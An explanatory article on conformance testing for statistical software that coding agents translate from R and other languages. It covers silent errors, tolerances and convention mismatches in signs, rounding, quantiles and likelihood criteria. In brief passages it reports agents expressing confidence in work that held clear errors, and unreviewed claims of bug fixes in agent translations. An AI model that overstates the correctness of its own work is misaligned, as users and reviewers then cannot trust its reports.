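# Conformance testing when AI agents rewrite statistical and scientific software

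## Why agents are rewriting statistical software, and what conformance testing checks

*r2py* (Cai and Li, 2026) describes a Python translation of rpart, the standard R package for decision trees, in which one default setting was 21 instead of 20. The program ran without a crash or warning. The only sign of the mistake was a slight discrepancy in the estimated prediction error of deeply grown trees, which looked like ordinary rounding noise.

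A *coding agent* is a language model that works over many steps towards a goal, reading and editing files and running programs. Coding agents can now translate a statistics package in hours or days, which makes *conformance testing* more important. Conformance testing checks that a program's results match those of an existing program or meet a written specification. It is the main defence against *silent errors*, which are wrong results produced without a crash or warning.

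The error in the Python version of rpart changed the default of a setting called minsplit from 20 to 21. The program builds decision trees, which divide data into smaller and smaller groups, and R Project's *Control for Rpart Fits* defines minsplit as the smallest group that the program will try to divide. A second setting, minbucket, limits how small the final groups can be. Its default is a third of minsplit, rounded, which is 7. In the R Project's source code for rpart, if a user sets only minbucket, minsplit becomes three times that value. The Python version filled in minbucket before checking whether the user had supplied it, so it applied this rule every time and raised minsplit to 21. The two programs differ only when a tree reaches a group of exactly 20 observations. Agents that compared the two versions line by line missed the error, and trial runs on realistic analyses did not reveal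 it. Cai and Li found it when they ran the old tests that ship with rpart.

### Why people rewrite software that works

A *rewrite*, or *port*, is a new implementation of an existing program, usually in another language or framework, that should do the same job. Cai and Li wanted one because statisticians tend to publish new methods as R packages, while much of machine learning and production work happens in Python. The main R archive holds about 25,000 packages. Python's scikit-learn library has decision trees, but they do not accept categorical predictors, such as blood type, or handle the censored data of survival studies. Bridge programs let Python call R, but the user must then install and maintain both.

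Other people rewrite software to make it faster, or because it has lost a dependency or a maintainer. Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues collected examples of each in *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*. RustQC cut the quality checks on one large RNA-sequencing dataset from more than 15 hours to about 15 minutes. MHCflurry, a predictor for immunology research, depended on an ageing version of the TensorFlow library. STAR, which matches RNA fragments to a genome, had more than 20,000 lines of C and C++, many users and no active maintainer.

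Academic incentives explain much of this. Researchers win funding and advance their careers through papers, and the accompanying software may serve a field for years with nobody paid to maintain it. Li and colleagues cite a study of more than 9,000 published R scripts, 74% of which failed on their first run in a clean environment. In another study they cite, 57.1% of 98 biological data tools failed when the researchers followed the documented installation instructions.

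None of this is new, but until recently a rewrite took too much labour for most groups to consider. Even agents have only recently succeeded. The RustQC and MHCflurry teams each tried in 2025 and either failed or gave up, then succeeded with later models.

### What the tests compare

The program being replaced usually serves as the *reference implementation*. Testers run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs, using code and data called the *test harness*. A reference implementation is one kind of *oracle*, which is any source of the right answer for a test. Another is a certified value, a result that a trusted body has computed to many digits for a published dataset. Simulated data can also serve as an oracle, because the tester picks the true value before generating the data and so knows what the program should recover. A reference implementation can show that the new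 program does what the old one did, but not that its results are correct.

Two correct programs often give different digits, which complicates comparing their outputs. Computers store most fractional numbers in *floating-point* form, a kind of scientific notation with a fixed number of binary digits (53 in the usual double precision, or roughly 16 decimal digits). One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the machine stores the nearest number available and rounds again after each operation. The order of operations can therefore change the result. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first, then 0.1, gives 0.6.

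Neither order is wrong, and a rewrite may legitimately change the order of additions, for example by using a different numerical library or running a calculation on several processor cores. The effect usually stays in the last digits, but a long calculation can enlarge it. Where a program must choose between two nearly tied options, a difference in the sixteenth digit can make the two versions choose differently. A real mistake can therefore be mistaken for rounding error. To reduce this ambiguity, Cai and Li kept rpart's compiled C code and translated only the R code around it, so that any divergence had to come from the translated part.

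Statistical programs pose another difficulty because their outputs are often estimates. An *estimator* is a rule that turns data into a guess at an unknown quantity. The mean and the median are both estimators of the centre of a population, but for the numbers 2, 3 and 10, the mean is 5 and the median is 3. A port that used one in place of the other would still return a believable number.

Many estimators find the value that makes the observed data most probable. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data, treated as a function of the unknown value. Suppose a coin gives seven heads and three tails in a particular order. If the chance of heads is p, the likelihood is p⁷(1 − p)³. It is about 0.00098 when p is 0.5 and peaks at about 0.00222 when p is 0.7, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is 0.7.

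Harder models have no formula for the peak, so the program climbs towards it in steps and stops when further steps gain almost nothing. It also works with logarithms, because the product of two thousand probabilities of one half is too small for double precision and would come out as zero. Taking logarithms turns the product into a long sum, whose result again depends on the order of addition. Two correct implementations can therefore stop at slightly different points, and somebody has to decide how large a difference is harmless.

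### Three standards of agreement

What a conformance test checks depends on what the rewrite is for. Some people want output that is identical byte for byte, which suits small changes to an existing program. For example, an agent cut the running time of HI.SIM, a simulator of DNA sequencing data, by about 31% without changing its output files. Comparing the files shows whether the old and new programs agree on each input tried.

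Byte identity is too strict a requirement for most programs that do a lot of floating-point arithmetic, particularly after a change of language. Their results are usually expected to agree within a *tolerance*, the largest difference between two results that a test accepts. A relative tolerance of one in a million, for instance, lets 1,000,001 pass for 1,000,000. Cai and Li required agreement within a tolerance, and point out that this is stricter than the usual standard in general code translation, where a new program succeeds if it computes recognisably the same thing.

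A looser aim is to reach the same scientific conclusion. Two analyses may pick out the same genes, or favour the same treatment, even though their numbers visibly differ. The contributor who sped up hifiasm, a program that assembles genomes, thought byte-identical output was too strict a requirement for the purpose, and instead required the new version to order the DNA fragments as well as the old one did.

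Meeting one of these standards does not guarantee meeting the others. P-values of 0.04999 and 0.05001 agree to within one part in a thousand, but a researcher using a 0.05 threshold would call only the first significant. Conversely, a user of the faulty rpart port might well have chosen the same final tree as a user of the original, though a strict numerical test would still have been right to fail the port.

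### Why a program that runs proves little

Li and colleagues call compilation and plausible-looking output "very weak evidence" of correctness, whichever standard applies. A compiler checks that code is well formed and, in many languages, that each value has a permitted type, but it cannot check whether the code implements the formula the programmer intended.

Running the program catches only a few more mistakes, because a mistake has to cause a forbidden operation before the program crashes. For example, in Cai and Li's port of KernSmooth, an R package for smoothing data, the translated code passed some arguments that the interface to the underlying Fortran no longer expected, which shifted every later argument by one place. One routine crashed, but four others returned wrong values without crashing.

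Plausibility is also a weak filter because people run statistical software when they do not know the answer. An expert will notice a negative variance or a probability of 3, but hardly anyone would notice a smoothing width computed from the full range of the data when R would have trimmed the data first. The Python code also had this fault. The field report by Li and colleagues describes similar problems, including changed numerical defaults and cases that the new program skipped without a message.

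Asking the agent whether its work is correct doesn't help much either. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the field report, says that agents often expressed confidence in work that contained clear errors.

Comparison with an oracle is stronger than any of these checks because the tester sets the expected answer before looking at the rewrite's answer. But it covers only the inputs that someone tries. The rpart port could have passed any number of comparisons on trees that never reached a group of 20.

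### The field report of July 2026

OpenAI published the field report on 28 July 2026. It contains eight case studies, most of them from computational biology. Li and colleagues sort the projects into six overlapping kinds, in rough order of scope: maintaining and packaging software, speeding up parts of an existing program, moving software to a new framework, translating it into a new language, fully rewriting it with changed algorithms for speed, and building new tools or methods.

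The groups that did the work wrote the case studies afterwards. Li and colleagues asked each group to cover the same topics, including the human role, the evidence for correctness and the failures along the way. They then standardised the accounts, checked them for internal consistency and examined some of the public code. They did not reproduce every benchmark or validate every result, and they state that the contributors are responsible for the figures.

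Li and colleagues acknowledge limits that are serious for some purposes. The projects followed no common protocol and were not chosen at random. All eight produced something usable, so the report can't be used to estimate how often such projects fail. Most of the judgements about time saved are the contributors' impressions. OpenAI sells Codex, one of the agents involved, and its employees wrote or co-wrote three of the eight studies. The list of tools is also slightly uncertain. OpenAI counts five projects that used Codex alone and three that combined it with Anthropic's Claude Code, but the contributors who rewrote STAR as rustar-aligner name only Claude Code.

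The accounts do agree on how the work went. Agents did best when they could check results against an external reference, such as the old program's output or an existing test suite. First versions often came quickly, but the last small discrepancies took far longer to resolve. Small artificial datasets allowed fast iteration, but real data kept exposing cases that the artificial data lacked. Projects needed more checking when they touched more software or changed scientific behaviour more.

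In seven of the eight projects, people decided what counted as success and put much of their effort into the testing. In the eighth, HI.SIM, the agent built its own benchmarks and checks after a single opening prompt, with identical output as the target.

The contributors had reason to present their projects well, so their complaints about how agents judge their own work are easier to believe than the speed figures, which nobody outside the projects has systematically checked.

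### Hundreds of packages at a time

Agents are rewriting more scientific software than the eight case studies cover. Li and colleagues mention several other groups rewriting genomics tools with agents. edgePython is a Python package based on edgeR, an R package for comparing gene activity between samples. Claude and Codex are credited in the package with most of its code, written under the direction of Lior Pachter.

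On a much larger scale, one Fortran programmer has used ChatGPT to translate 490 R packages into modern Fortran, a number equal to about 2% of the main R archive. The packages cover time series, finance, missing data, optimisation, numerical mathematics and probability distributions. The programmer supplies a package's source code and asks for its computational algorithms without the plotting. ChatGPT returns a Fortran package in 10 to 20 minutes, translating any C or C++ code as well. At that pace, all 490 would take about 80 to 165 hours of machine time. In about 100 speed tests, the median translation ran 5.4 times as fast as the R version.

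ChatGPT tests its translations against the R originals, but people have checked them much less. The programmer has looked at the results for one package, rugarch, which models changing volatility in financial returns, and thinks they look correct, but no person has verified the translations in general. Cai and Li ran 1,364 tests on two packages and found new defects at each of four stages of checking. It would be surprising if 490 quicker translations contained no defects. *Time series analysis library*, a forum post about a Fortran library that GPT-5.6 Sol produced from 48 R packages, describes coding algorithms as almost free by now and verifying and organising them as the main work left.

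For about a quarter of the 490 packages, ChatGPT's output also includes a claim that the translation fixes a flaw in the R code. The programmer has not yet reviewed these claims, so a mismatch between the Fortran and R results for one of these packages could come from a fixed bug or a new one.

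## Sign, parameter and rounding conventions

A rewrite and its reference implementation may disagree without a bug in the ordinary sense, because they can follow different *conventions*. A convention is a choice that sources make differently and that changes the number reported. For example, statisticians write the same model in several ways, and packages differ in how they define parameters, round numbers and calculate quartiles. Any of these choices works if a program uses it consistently. Errors come from mixing conventions, such as when a formula copied correctly from one textbook is used in code that follows another.

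Coding agents can easily mix up sign, parameter and rounding conventions because their training text probably contains both versions of any common formula, and the surrounding code rarely indicates which version it needs. Most published cases still come from human programmers, since the conflicting conventions predate coding agents by decades.

### Plus or minus

Many time-series models use the last forecast error to improve the next forecast. The simplest is the first-order *moving-average* model:

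xₜ = μ + eₜ + θeₜ₋₁

Here μ is the mean of the series, eₜ is the random shock at time t, and θ is the coefficient on the previous shock. Some texts write the last term with a minus sign. R's arima function uses a plus sign, and R Project's *ARIMA Modelling of Time Series* notes that the function's moving-average coefficients therefore have the opposite sign to those in the documentation for S-PLUS, a commercial relative of R. An early help page by Ripley adds that the S-PLUS function also left the mean out of the model and used a different form of the likelihood, so flipping the sign alone would not have made the two programs agree.

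Suppose R estimates the moving-average coefficient θ as 0.5, and the last residual (the last observation minus its forecast) was 2. The moving-average term then adds 1 to the next forecast. If a port uses R's coefficient but has a minus sign before θ in its forecasting formula, it subtracts 1 instead. The two forecasts differ by 2, and neither looks odd.

A test of the variance would miss this sign error. The variance of the series is σ²(1 + θ²), where σ² is the variance of the shocks, so it is 1.25σ² whether θ is 0.5 or −0.5. Forecasts two or more steps ahead also agree, because the θ term affects only the first step and both programs then forecast the mean. The error does show up in a one-step forecast after a large residual, and in the correlation between neighbouring values, θ/(1 + θ²), which is 0.4 with one sign and −0.4 with the other.

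A port that uses the minus sign everywhere makes no forecasting error, because it estimates −0.5 where R estimates 0.5 and the two minus signs cancel. Errors arise when a coefficient from one program is used in the other. Showing that a port can recover its own coefficient from data it simulated therefore proves little. The tester has to give the port a coefficient from the reference implementation.

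Autoregressive coefficients, which multiply past values of the series itself, have the same problem. The model xₜ = 0.8xₜ₋₁ + eₜ can also be written as xₜ − 0.8xₜ₋₁ = eₜ, and a program that uses the second form stores the coefficient as −0.8. Reading that value as the coefficient in the first form turns a smoothly wandering series into one that zigzags, again with the same variance.

Programs differ in the direction a lag shifts a time series. In R, lag(x, 1) shifts a series so that each date shows the next value, not the previous one. For the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the entry at time 3 is 4. The website of the textbook *Time Series Analysis and Its Applications* describes this as untypical of other programs and traces it to S-PLUS. A port that reverses the direction could use tomorrow's value to predict today's. A test on a rising series such as 1 to 5 reveals the mistake, but a test that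 checks only the correlation of a series with its own past does not, because that correlation is the same in both directions.

### Signs in likelihood calculations

Maximum-likelihood programs add another sign change. Most optimisation routines search for a minimum, so the program gives them the log-likelihood multiplied by −1. For the earlier coin, which gave seven heads and three tails, the maximum log-likelihood is about −6.109. The minimiser finds the same estimate, 0.7, but returns 6.109.

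If a port reports the negative log-likelihood, 6.109, as the log-likelihood, every comparison of models by that value is reversed. A fair coin has a log-likelihood of −6.931 on these data, which is worse than the fitted model's −6.109. With the signs flipped, the fair coin has the higher value and appears to fit better. Checking only the estimate misses the error, because the estimate is 0.7 in both cases. The tester needs to compare the log-likelihood itself, including its sign. Requiring a negative value would reject some correct results, because continuous data can have probability densities above 1, whose logarithms are positive.

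The sign also matters for standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of an estimate. The program computes them from the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood, which measures how sharply the curve bends at its peak. With one parameter, the Hessian is a single number, about −47.6 for the coin. Changing its sign and inverting it gives a variance of 0.021, and the square root of the variance is the standard error, 0.145. A program that minimised the negative log-likelihood already has +47.6, so it must invert that number without changing the sign.

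With the wrong sign, the variance comes out as −0.021, which has no real square root. Most languages return a "not a number" value, which somebody will probably notice. The error becomes silent if a programmer or an agent hides it by taking the absolute value of the variance. Each individual standard error is then correct, but the covariances between estimates still have the wrong sign. For example, if two estimates each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5, the variance of their difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. With the covariance at −0.5, it becomes 3. A test of the standard error of a difference therefore fails even though tests of the individual standard errors pass.

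Taking the absolute value also hides negative variances, which the software should report to the user because they can mean that the search stopped somewhere other than a peak. Even when everything works, the standard errors that arima derives from the Hessian may be only a rough guide, as the R Project cautions.

### The mean that R labels "intercept"

A first-order autoregressive model has a constant, c:

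xₜ = c + φxₜ₋₁ + eₜ

If the series has a stable mean μ, averaging both sides of the equation gives μ = c + φμ, so the constant c equals μ(1 − φ), not μ itself. With φ = 0.8 and a mean of 10, the constant is 2.

R's arima function estimates the mean but labels it "intercept", which most people would take to be the constant. Suppose an AR(1) model has a coefficient of 0.8 and a mean of 10. After an observation of 10, a port that uses 10 as the constant c in xₜ = c + 0.8xₜ₋₁ will forecast 18, 24.4 and 29.52. Its forecasts will eventually settle at 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50, when they should stay at 10.

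*Time Series Analysis and Its Applications* shows this confusion in R's output. For a simulated series, R reported an autoregressive coefficient of 0.8971 and an "intercept" of 50.6304, but the constant was actually 5.21. Using 50.63 as the constant would produce forecasts that approach about 492. When the website's author reported the label to R's developers, they answered that it was a matter of opinion. Another R function, ar.ols, printed an intercept of 4.806 for the same series. That value is the constant, and it differs from 5.21 only because ar.ols uses a different estimation method. An agent reading R code therefore can't assume that "intercept" means the same thing in two R functions.

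This has caused at least one bug in a published package. In *arima*, a message to R's developers, Chaussé (2009) reported an error in the forecasting function of fGarch, an R package for modelling volatility, and blamed it on the label.

With several autoregressive coefficients, the constant is μ(1 − φ₁ − … − φₚ), as R-bloggers' *Constants and ARIMA models in R* explains. The error disappears whenever the coefficients add up to zero or the mean is zero. A zero mean is the danger in testing, because programmers often simulate test data that way. Adding 100 to every observation is a simple way to expose the mistake. Every forecast should then rise by 100, but with φ at 0.8, the faulty port's next forecast rises by 180.

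R has another rule about constants that is easy to miss when porting code. Analysts often *difference* a series before modelling it, which means replacing each value with its change from the previous one. When arima differences the series itself, it leaves out the constant. When the user differences the data before calling arima, R includes a mean by default. The textbook's website shows the effect on a simulated series that rises by 1 per step on average. The model fitted to the differenced data estimates an average rise of 1.1163 per step, and its forecasts keep climbing. When arima differences the original series itself, the model has no constant, so its forecasts level off.

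The website says that omitting the constant is wrong for data with a trend, and suggests giving R the time index as an extra predictor as a workaround. A port that included the constant would forecast such data better but fail a conformance test against R. Test data without a trend would nearly hide the difference, because the estimated constant would be close to zero.

### Variances, precisions and divisors

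Programs can describe the spread of a normal distribution by its standard deviation, its variance (the square of the standard deviation) or its *precision* (one divided by the variance). R's normal-distribution functions take a standard deviation, while the BUGS family of Bayesian programs takes a precision. An unlabelled 4 in the code could therefore mean a standard deviation of 4, 2 or 0.5.

The consequences are largest in Bayesian models, which combine the data with a *prior*, a distribution that expresses what the analyst believed beforehand. A precision of 0.01 gives a vague prior with a variance of 100. Suppose the prior is centred on zero and there is one observation, 5, with a variance of 1. The estimate is 5 × 100/101, or about 4.95, so the prior has almost no effect. If a port treats 0.01 as the variance, the prior pulls the estimate down to about 0.05. The worst test value is 1,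 because a standard deviation of 1 is also a variance of 1 and a precision of 1, and it is the value a programmer is most likely to try first. For models with several variables, the identity matrix hides the error in the same way.

Programs can also differ in the divisor they use for variance, which is a milder version of the problem. To calculate a variance, a program adds up the squared distances from the mean and divides by either n, the number of observations, or n − 1. Dividing by n is right when the data are the whole population, and dividing by n − 1 corrects a bias when they are a sample. In *statistics*, the documentation of a standard Python module, D'Aprano applies both divisors to the same six numbers and gets standard deviations of 0.987 and 1.081. R's sd function divides by n − 1, but the std function in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, divides by n by default. An agent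 that translates sd directly as std, or the reverse, changes every result by a small factor.

Standard deviations calculated with divisors n − 1 and n differ by a factor of the square root of n/(n − 1). With two observations the difference is 41%. With a thousand it is 0.05%, so a test with a tolerance of one part in a thousand would miss the error. Small datasets are therefore better for this check, although programmers often regard large ones as the more serious test. One of the checks in polars-statistics' *R Validation*, which compares a Python library built on Rust with R, fits a line to five points and calculates several kinds of standard error that allow for uneven noise. Two of these differ only in a divisor, and R gives 0.03178 and 0.04103 for the slope. On five thousand points the two would differ by about 0.02%.

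Making divisors consistent can also break a port. The R package moderndive, which teachers use in introductory courses, has a Python version, and moderndive's *R compatibility notes* list the R conventions that the Python version copies on purpose. One summary function reports a mean squared error that divides by n and a residual standard error that divides by n − p, where p is the number of fitted coefficients. With ten observations, two coefficients and squared residuals that add up to 80, the mean squared error is 8. Its square root is 2.83, while the residual standard error is 3.16. An agent might well take this difference for a mistake and use the same divisor for both, and the port would then no longer match R.

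### Which way to round a half

Most people learn at school to round halves up. Computers often use *half-to-even*, which rounds a tie to the even neighbour, so 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 become 0, 2 and 2. Rounding *half away from zero* gives 1, 2 and 3. *Rounding to Decimal Digits in Binary* (Mächler, 2020) explains that the school rule pushes totals slightly upwards when all the numbers are positive. Half-to-even avoids this by rounding about as many ties down as up.

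The round functions in R and Python use half-to-even rounding. The round function in SAS, the commercial package that drug companies have long relied on, rounds halves away from zero. So 12.5 becomes 13 in SAS and 12 in R, and CAMIS's *R v SAS rounding* concludes that both are right, because each function behaves as documented. Each language also offers the other's rule under a different name. pharmaverse (2023), a site about R tools for the drug industry, lists rounde in SAS, and janitor::round_half_up and tidytlg::roundSAS in R. Translating round in one language as round in the other therefore changes how halves are rounded. Fortran's nearest-integer function also rounds halves away from zero, so the hundreds of R packages that ChatGPT has translated into Fortran risk the same error wherever they round.

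Test values of 0.5 and 2.5 distinguish rounding half to even from rounding half away from zero, but 1.5 and 3.5 do not, because their even neighbour is also the one further from zero. Some calculations happen to give the same result under either rule. In rpart, for example, minbucket defaults to a third of minsplit, rounded, and a third of a whole number is never exactly halfway between two integers.

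Rounding needs separate tests for negative numbers. A common recipe for rounding halves up is to add 0.5 and take the next whole number down, which turns −2.5 into −2. Rounding halves away from zero gives −3. Rounding half to even also gives −2, so a test with −2.5 alone can't distinguish it from the recipe. The blogger nacnudus (2016) translated some rounding functions from MATLAB to R by hand. The MATLAB code depended on a built-in function that rounds halves away from zero. R's round function doesn't do that, so nacnudus had to find one for R that did. The port still failed on negative numbers, apparently because of how R calculates remainders. In R, the remainder of −1.5 divided by 2 is 0.5, whereas the usual C function returns −1.5.

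Thresholds are prone to the same kind of error as ties. "Less than" and "at most" differ only when a value equals the limit. One agent-written port, rustar-aligner, had a strict-inequality error.

Rounding at a threshold can change a medical classification. Clinical trials grade side effects from 1 to 5 using a published table, which gives the limits for blood calcium in two units. *The Problems Surrounding Rounding* (McGrogan and Widel, 2026) gives the example of a reading of 3.4 mmol/L, which is grade 3. Multiplying by 4.007 converts it to 13.6 mg/dL, which is grade 4 because that grade starts above 13.5 mg/dL. The grades differ because the published limits are rounded and don't quite correspond. A port that converts units before grading will therefore give this reading a different grade from an original that grades first. A test with a reading of 4.0 mmol/L would miss the difference, since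 that is well above the grade 4 limit in both units.

### Decimals that binary cannot hold

Rounding to decimal places is harder than rounding to whole numbers because a number that looks like a tie usually isn't one. Binary can represent one half exactly but not most decimals, so the computer stores 0.15 as a number slightly below 0.15. R Project's *Rounding of Numbers* therefore warns that rounding 0.15 to one decimal place could give 0.1 or 0.2. In a Python forum thread, *Trying to understand rounding*, a user found that `round` turns 3.805 into 3.81 but 4.805 into 4.8. This happens because the computer stores 3.805 as a slightly higher number and 4.805 as a slightly lower one.

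Programmers have implemented rounding in different ways, and R's method has changed. Mächler, one of R's developers, describes how a bug report in 2019 led to a new algorithm in version 4.0.0. The new algorithm computes two candidates, one rounded down and one rounded up, and picks the one nearer to the stored number. If they are equally near, it picks the one with an even last digit.

Mächler's example is 9.18665 rounded to four places, which gave 9.1867 in R 3.6 and gives 9.1866 in R 4. R 4 measures the distance from the stored number to the stored versions of 9.1866 and 9.1867, neither of which is exact. The measured distances are equal, so it treats the case as a tie and chooses the even digit. The stored number is about 9.1866500000000002, slightly above the halfway point, so treating it as an exact fraction, as the programmer Steven Dirkse argued for, gives 9.1867. R's text-formatting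 function, sprintf, also gives 9.1867, so two functions in a current version of R can round the same number differently. Python's round also works from the exact stored value, so a Python port that calls it will match R 3.6 on this input and fail against R 4.

While the change was in development, it broke a test in jsonlite, a widely used R package for exchanging data. The test failed because its expected value depended on a particular version of R, not because of a mistake in jsonlite. Any port tested against stored R results has the same dependence.

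R functions that imitate SAS rounding have their own quirks. The one in the cards package, whose code appears in *Rounding of Numbers* (2024), adds a half plus a tiny constant, about 0.000000015, before cutting off the remaining digits. The constant ensures that a half still rounds up when the computer has stored it as slightly less, but it also causes 0.49999999 to round up to 1. CAMIS notes that this function and SAS's own round both give incorrect answers in rare cases, and that the cases differ. These differences hardly matter in an ordinary table of results, but somebody will probably have to investigate them if a test demands identical output on millions of values.

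It helps to test the tie rule and the decimal algorithm separately. Rounding 0.5 and 2.5 to whole numbers tests the tie rule, because binary floating point represents both exactly. A value like 9.18665 tests the algorithm, but most decimals, such as 9.1868, test neither.

### Nine ways to find a quartile

The lower quartile is the value below which about a quarter of the data lie. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, R gives 1.75, Python's statistics module gives 1.25 and SAS gives 1.5, each using a different recognised definition.

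In 1996 the statisticians Rob Hyndman and Yanan Fan listed nine definitions of a sample quantile that they had found in statistical software. R Project's *Sample Quantiles* gives one formula for all nine. For n sorted data values and a desired fraction p, it calculates a position np + m, where m depends on the definition. If j is the whole-number part of that position, the quantile is the j-th value, the next value, or a weighted average of the two.

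R's default quantile method, type 7, sets m to 1 − p. For the lower quartile of four sorted numbers, the position is 4 × 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.75, so the quartile is three quarters of the way from the first number to the second. Type 6 sets m to p, which puts the position at 1.25. SAS uses type 2, which averages the np-th value and the next one when np is a whole number, and otherwise takes the value at the next whole-number position.

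| Definition | Position or rule | Lower quartile of 1, 2, 3, 4 | Default in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 | Average two values if np is whole, otherwise take the next value up | 1.5 | SAS |
| Type 6 | (n + 1)p | 1.25 | Minitab, SPSS, Python's statistics module |
| Type 7 | 1 + (n − 1)p | 1.75 | R, NumPy |
| Type 8 | (n + 1/3)p + 1/3 | 1.42 | No major package |

Hyndman and Fan hoped their paper would lead everyone to settle on the type 8 quantile definition. Twenty years later, Hyndman called the paper "a complete failure" in that respect (quoted in Peters, 2018, *Adding quantile to the statistics module*). Several packages instead offer all the definitions as options.

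The median is a poor test of a port's quantile function, because types 2, 6, 7 and 8 always agree on it. Large samples are little better. SAS's *Sample quantiles* (2017) plots the SAS and R defaults for 100 random numbers, and the two sets of points nearly coincide. Adding a single number to a small test dataset can also hide the difference. For 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the SAS and R defaults agree on both quartiles, with a lower quartile of 2. Python's statistics module gives a lower quartile of 1.5 by default, so this dataset still distinguishes it from R. Locutus, a library that ports functions from Python and other languages to JavaScript, uses the same dataset to check both of the Python module's methods.

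Differences between quantile definitions show most clearly in extreme quantiles of small samples. In an example from a companion post by SAS (2017), the 0.901 quantile of the numbers 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5 and 8 is 5, 5.03, 7.733 or 8, depending on the SAS option. Such a difference arose in practice when the post's author calculated the 90th percentile of a small set of measurements from the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, and got a different figure from the one in the magazine *Significance*.

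A port can go wrong even when the programmer knows about the nine quantile definitions, because SAS numbers its five options differently from R. According to a table from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, SAS option 5 is R's type 2, and SAS option 2 is R's type 3. An agent that translates option 2 in SAS code as type = 2 in R therefore changes the definition, and the lower quartile of 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes 1.5 instead of 1.

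Documentation can also mislead. An older edition of R Project's *Sample Quantiles*, from version 3.6.0, labels type 3 the "SAS definition". The current edition lists type 2 as the SAS default and type 3 as the default until about 2010. The prose in the companion post by SAS reverses the two cases of the default rule, taking a single data value when np is whole and averaging when it isn't. Under the reversed rule, the 0.45 quantile of the ten numbers would be 1.5, but the post's own program returns 2. An agent that implemented the prose as written would produce a wrong function, and only running SAS or noticing the contradiction would reveal the error.

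### Comparing SAS, R and Python

Drug companies have dealt with these differences for years, as many of them add R and Python to work they used to do entirely in SAS. A working group called CAMIS (Comparing Analysis Method Implementations in Software) records these differences in a public repository. The repository covers much more than rounding. For example, CAMIS's *R vs SAS vs Python Survey Summary Statistics* compares how the three languages estimate quantities from survey samples. The group's white paper, published by the industry association PHUSE, suggests questions that help statisticians find the source of a discrepancy, but it doesn't tell them which answer to choose.

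Choosing a convention is usually simpler for a port, because it can follow the reference implementation, but noticing that there is a choice is hard. The Python version of moderndive addresses this by listing its deliberate departures from normal Python practice, one of which concerns the confidence interval for a proportion. R uses the Wilson interval, while statsmodels, a standard Python library, uses the Wald interval by default. If none of ten patients responds to a drug, the basic Wilson formula gives a 95% interval from 0 to about 28%, and the Wald formula gives an interval from 0 to 0. With 500 responses among 1,000 patients, the two intervals are almost identical. A list like this would be useful to a coding agent, which could otherwise mistake the departures for errors and restore the usual Python behaviour.

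Stored results from the original program protect a convention better than a written note does. expdpy's *Parity with ExPanDaR* describes a Python port of an R package for exploring data. Its developers calculated standard deviations, quantiles and correlations once in R, saved the results and check the port against them on every test run. They also run slower tests that call the R package directly. Checking against saved results keeps the port from drifting, and the live tests show when R itself has changed, as it did with rounding in version 4.0.0.

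## Likelihoods and model-selection criteria

Statistical programs often fit several models to the same data and select the one with the best score. They compute the score from the log-likelihood, but they differ in which of its terms they include and in how they count parameters and observations. Some of these differences shift every model's score equally, so the same model is selected. Others change which model is selected, and a port's forecasts can then be far from the original's even though every formula in the port is defensible.

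### AIC, AICc and BIC

Giving a model another parameter can't lower its maximum likelihood, so choosing by likelihood alone would favour the biggest model. *Information criteria* add a penalty for each parameter. If L is the maximum likelihood, k the number of estimated parameters and n the number of observations, the three common criteria are:

AIC = −2 log L + 2k

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

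BIC = −2 log L + k log n

Analysts compare models using Akaike's information criterion (AIC), a version of it corrected for small samples (AICc), or the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), and prefer the model with the lowest value of the chosen criterion. BIC penalises each parameter more heavily than AIC when there are eight or more observations.

For the earlier coin, which gave seven heads in ten tosses, −2 log L is 13.86 if the coin is fair and 12.22 if the program estimates the chance of heads. Estimating the chance lowers −2 log L by about 1.6, but AIC adds a penalty of 2 for the extra parameter, so the fair-coin model has the lower, and so better, AIC.

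### Dropping constants

The log-likelihood of a normal model includes terms such as log 2π that are the same whatever the parameters. Many programs leave them out because they don't affect the estimates. The ets function in forecast, a popular R package for time series, is one example. It fits *exponential smoothing* models, which update a running level (and sometimes a trend and a seasonal pattern) after each observation. Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, give the quantity that it minimises in place of −2 log L:

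n log(Σεₜ²) + 2 Σ log|rₜ|

Here εₜ is the one-step forecast error. If the model has additive errors, rₜ is 1 and the second sum is zero. If it has multiplicative errors, εₜ is the error as a fraction of the forecast, and rₜ is the forecast.

An updated edition of the article applies ets to 55 years of US electricity generation and reports an AIC of 634.04. For the same data, the package's auto.arima function gives 578.67. Hyndman and Khandakar warn that the two functions' criteria are not comparable. The terms that ets leaves out add up to n(1 + log 2π − log n), or −64.3 for 55 observations, and restoring them would lower the ets figure to 569.7 and reverse the ranking. The comparison would still be invalid, because auto.arima's likelihood describes the 54 yearly changes rather than the 55 levels.

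The missing constant cancels when ets compares models, because every candidate uses the same observations. A port that restored the constant would choose the same models as R but fail any test that compared the printed AICs. A test can avoid this by comparing the difference in AIC between two models.

A program that compares models has to keep the sum of log|rₜ|, because its value depends on the model. Suppose ten forecasts of 100 each miss by 5. The first term is 55.2 with additive errors and −36.9 with multiplicative errors, because the multiplicative errors are only 0.05 each. The second term adds 92.1 to the multiplicative model, which makes the two equal. Without it, the multiplicative model would score much better on almost any series of large numbers. For the same parameter values, the two models give the same point forecasts but different prediction intervals, so checking the point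 forecasts wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Counting the variance

Some programs count the estimated error variance of a model with normal errors as a parameter, and some don't. Counting it adds 2 to every model's AIC and log n to every model's BIC, so the ranking stays the same.

AICc's penalty increases by more with each added parameter, so whether a program counts the variance as a parameter can change which model it selects. With 12 observations, the penalty (2k plus the correction) is 9 for three parameters, 13.71 for four and 20 for five. Moving from a three-parameter model to a four-parameter model therefore adds 4.71. If the program also counts the variance, the same models have four and five parameters, and the penalty increases by 6.29. An extra parameter that reduces −2 log L by 5.5 therefore lowers AICc under the first count but raises it under the second. Plain AIC adds 2 under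 either count, so it favors the larger model in both cases.

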